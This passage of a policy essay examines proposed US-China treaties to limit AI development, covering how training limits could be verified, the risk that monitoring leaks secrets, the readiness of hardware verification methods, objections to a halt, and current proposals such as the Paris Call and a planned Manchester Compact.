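It also weakens an assumption behind the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the treaty could concentrate on training and leave people fairly free to run the models they had. They warned that this would change if models could automate much AI research. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A government that adopted the draft now would need much closer monitoring of how people use existing models.

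Governments also know little about how far automation has gone inside companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring American developers to tell the US government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### How better monitoring can expose more

To verify limits on training, inspectors have to learn what happens inside data centres that may also be used for commercial and intelligence work. Daley argues that better monitoring can make states less willing to accept it.

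In his example, a more modest bargain than MIRI's, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not cap their size. Each would gain warning of what the other was building. A data centre might report only its total chip use each week, to show that it had hidden nothing. But a rival could combine those weekly figures with satellite photographs, electricity readings and job advertisements, and might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. It could also keep the figures and analyse them again later with better AI.

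A state that fears spying will supply less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite the doubt as proof that the agreement cannot be verified. The demand for access increases the first state's fear of spying, so it shares even less.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the minimum transparency an agreement needs and the maximum a state can safely allow, because inspectors learn more from the same data. The room for a deal shrinks only if the maximum falls faster than the minimum. Daley does not show that it will, but the danger is more serious for AI than for missiles, because the same technology analyses the evidence and produces the secrets.

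His remedy is *filterability*. Monitoring equipment should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The sealed device that reports on a warhead with a red or green light works this way. A data centre could similarly report only whether any undeclared run had exceeded the limit.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. If a rival could ask whether a training run exceeded a limit, and choose a different limit each time, each answer could halve the range of possible sizes. Ten such answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width (1/2¹⁰). Daley therefore wants designers to test what leaks after repeated questions and when a rival combines the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks,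 but Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filtering also cannot limit what spies learn by other means.

Filtering also can't create a shared interest in the agreement. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival warning. The warning must arrive during the training run, because once the model is finished, its owner can copy it and hide it.

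### What inspectors could use now

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready they are. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, electricity readings, export controls and visits to data centres. Software has also recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from patterns of power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

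The methods that rival states would need most are the least mature. These include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years before enough chips contain them. Even over the shortest total, 5.5 years, efficiency would grow roughly 400-fold if it kept tripling each year, as it has historically (3^5.5). The number of operations could therefore stop being a useful measure of a model's capability long before the meters are in place.

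Equipment that operators can add to existing data centres may be ready sooner. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, sketches such a system. One technique is *recomputation*, in which inspectors rerun random pieces of the recorded work and compare the results. If an operator had falsified 2% of the pieces, inspectors who reran 100 would have an 87% chance of catching at least one falsified piece (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

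*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a recomputation pilot that the firm built on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the failures too. The second project should produce better evidence, because a treaty would have to withstand deliberate cheating. Both are tiny compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips.

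*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could confirm that they stayed off, and the data centres could restart once better tools were available. As a fallback, the MIRI draft also requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the coalition can't verify. Shutdowns are easy to check, but they also stop the AI services that the treaty permits.

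Technical work on verification could start before governments agree on anything, as the seismologists' work did for the test ban. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends starting even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to compare techniques, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Daley thinks such work needs short cycles of testing and revision, because AI is developing too quickly for it to take two decades.

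### Objections to limiting development

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the benefits of better AI. The MIRI draft exempts some work, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but general-purpose models also help with science and medicine, and no exemption can preserve the discoveries that would have depended on better ones. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 could reasonably reject that trade-off.

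Checking the research ban would also require surveillance. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies. Scher also lists monitoring software on work computers, and warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is close, but otherwise people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent something that was not imminent.

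A third objection is that honest states would stop while cheats carried on. The draft's responses to cheating include sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. But its rules for finding cheats have a serious gap. The United States or China could block a search of its own territory, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that at first consists only of those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, the council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. Better drafting could close the gap, but the United States and China might each insist on keeping the veto.

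A halt also preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, as a ban on producing fissile material would. The draft would let everyone keep running existing models, the best of which are American. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give up throttling in exchange for an agreed pace. Pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also give China a reason to cheat later.

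Other critics would regulate what developers do with a finished model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that whether and how developers release advanced models can directly affect risk. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic finished a model, Mythos, but chose not to release it to the public. A rule on release would not restrict research, and regulators could test the actual model instead of guessing its abilities from the size of the training run. A public release is also as easy to detect as a nuclear test.

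Rules on releasing and using AI models work best with developers who want customers. They offer much less protection against a secret military project, or against a model that is dangerous before anyone releases it. A company or an army can use a model internally, and outsiders would see very little. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model, and once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it.

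### Current proposals

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI (the most capable models) is the rational choice for both countries. An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because a reckless project might end in disaster for everyone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p is above 50%. Verification can make restraint rational by raising p. If racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better whatever the rival did, unless the agreement also punished cheating.

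Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published on the legal website Just Security, argues that states can constrain how developers build and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The model regulates conduct at both stages, so states would not have to choose between limiting development and limiting deployment. Audits suit companies that have declared their work and want to stay in business. But audits would not find a project that a government had hidden, so covering such projects would also require some control of chips.

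The proposals backed by governments or companies also concern conduct. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on slowing AI development, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

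Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Like the Paris Call, it would mainly govern conduct. Neither limits the number of chips or the size of training runs, and both resemble confidence-building measures more than ceilings on missiles.

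MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty presents steps like these as a possible start. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would notify each other of major training runs. They would then begin negotiating limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them.
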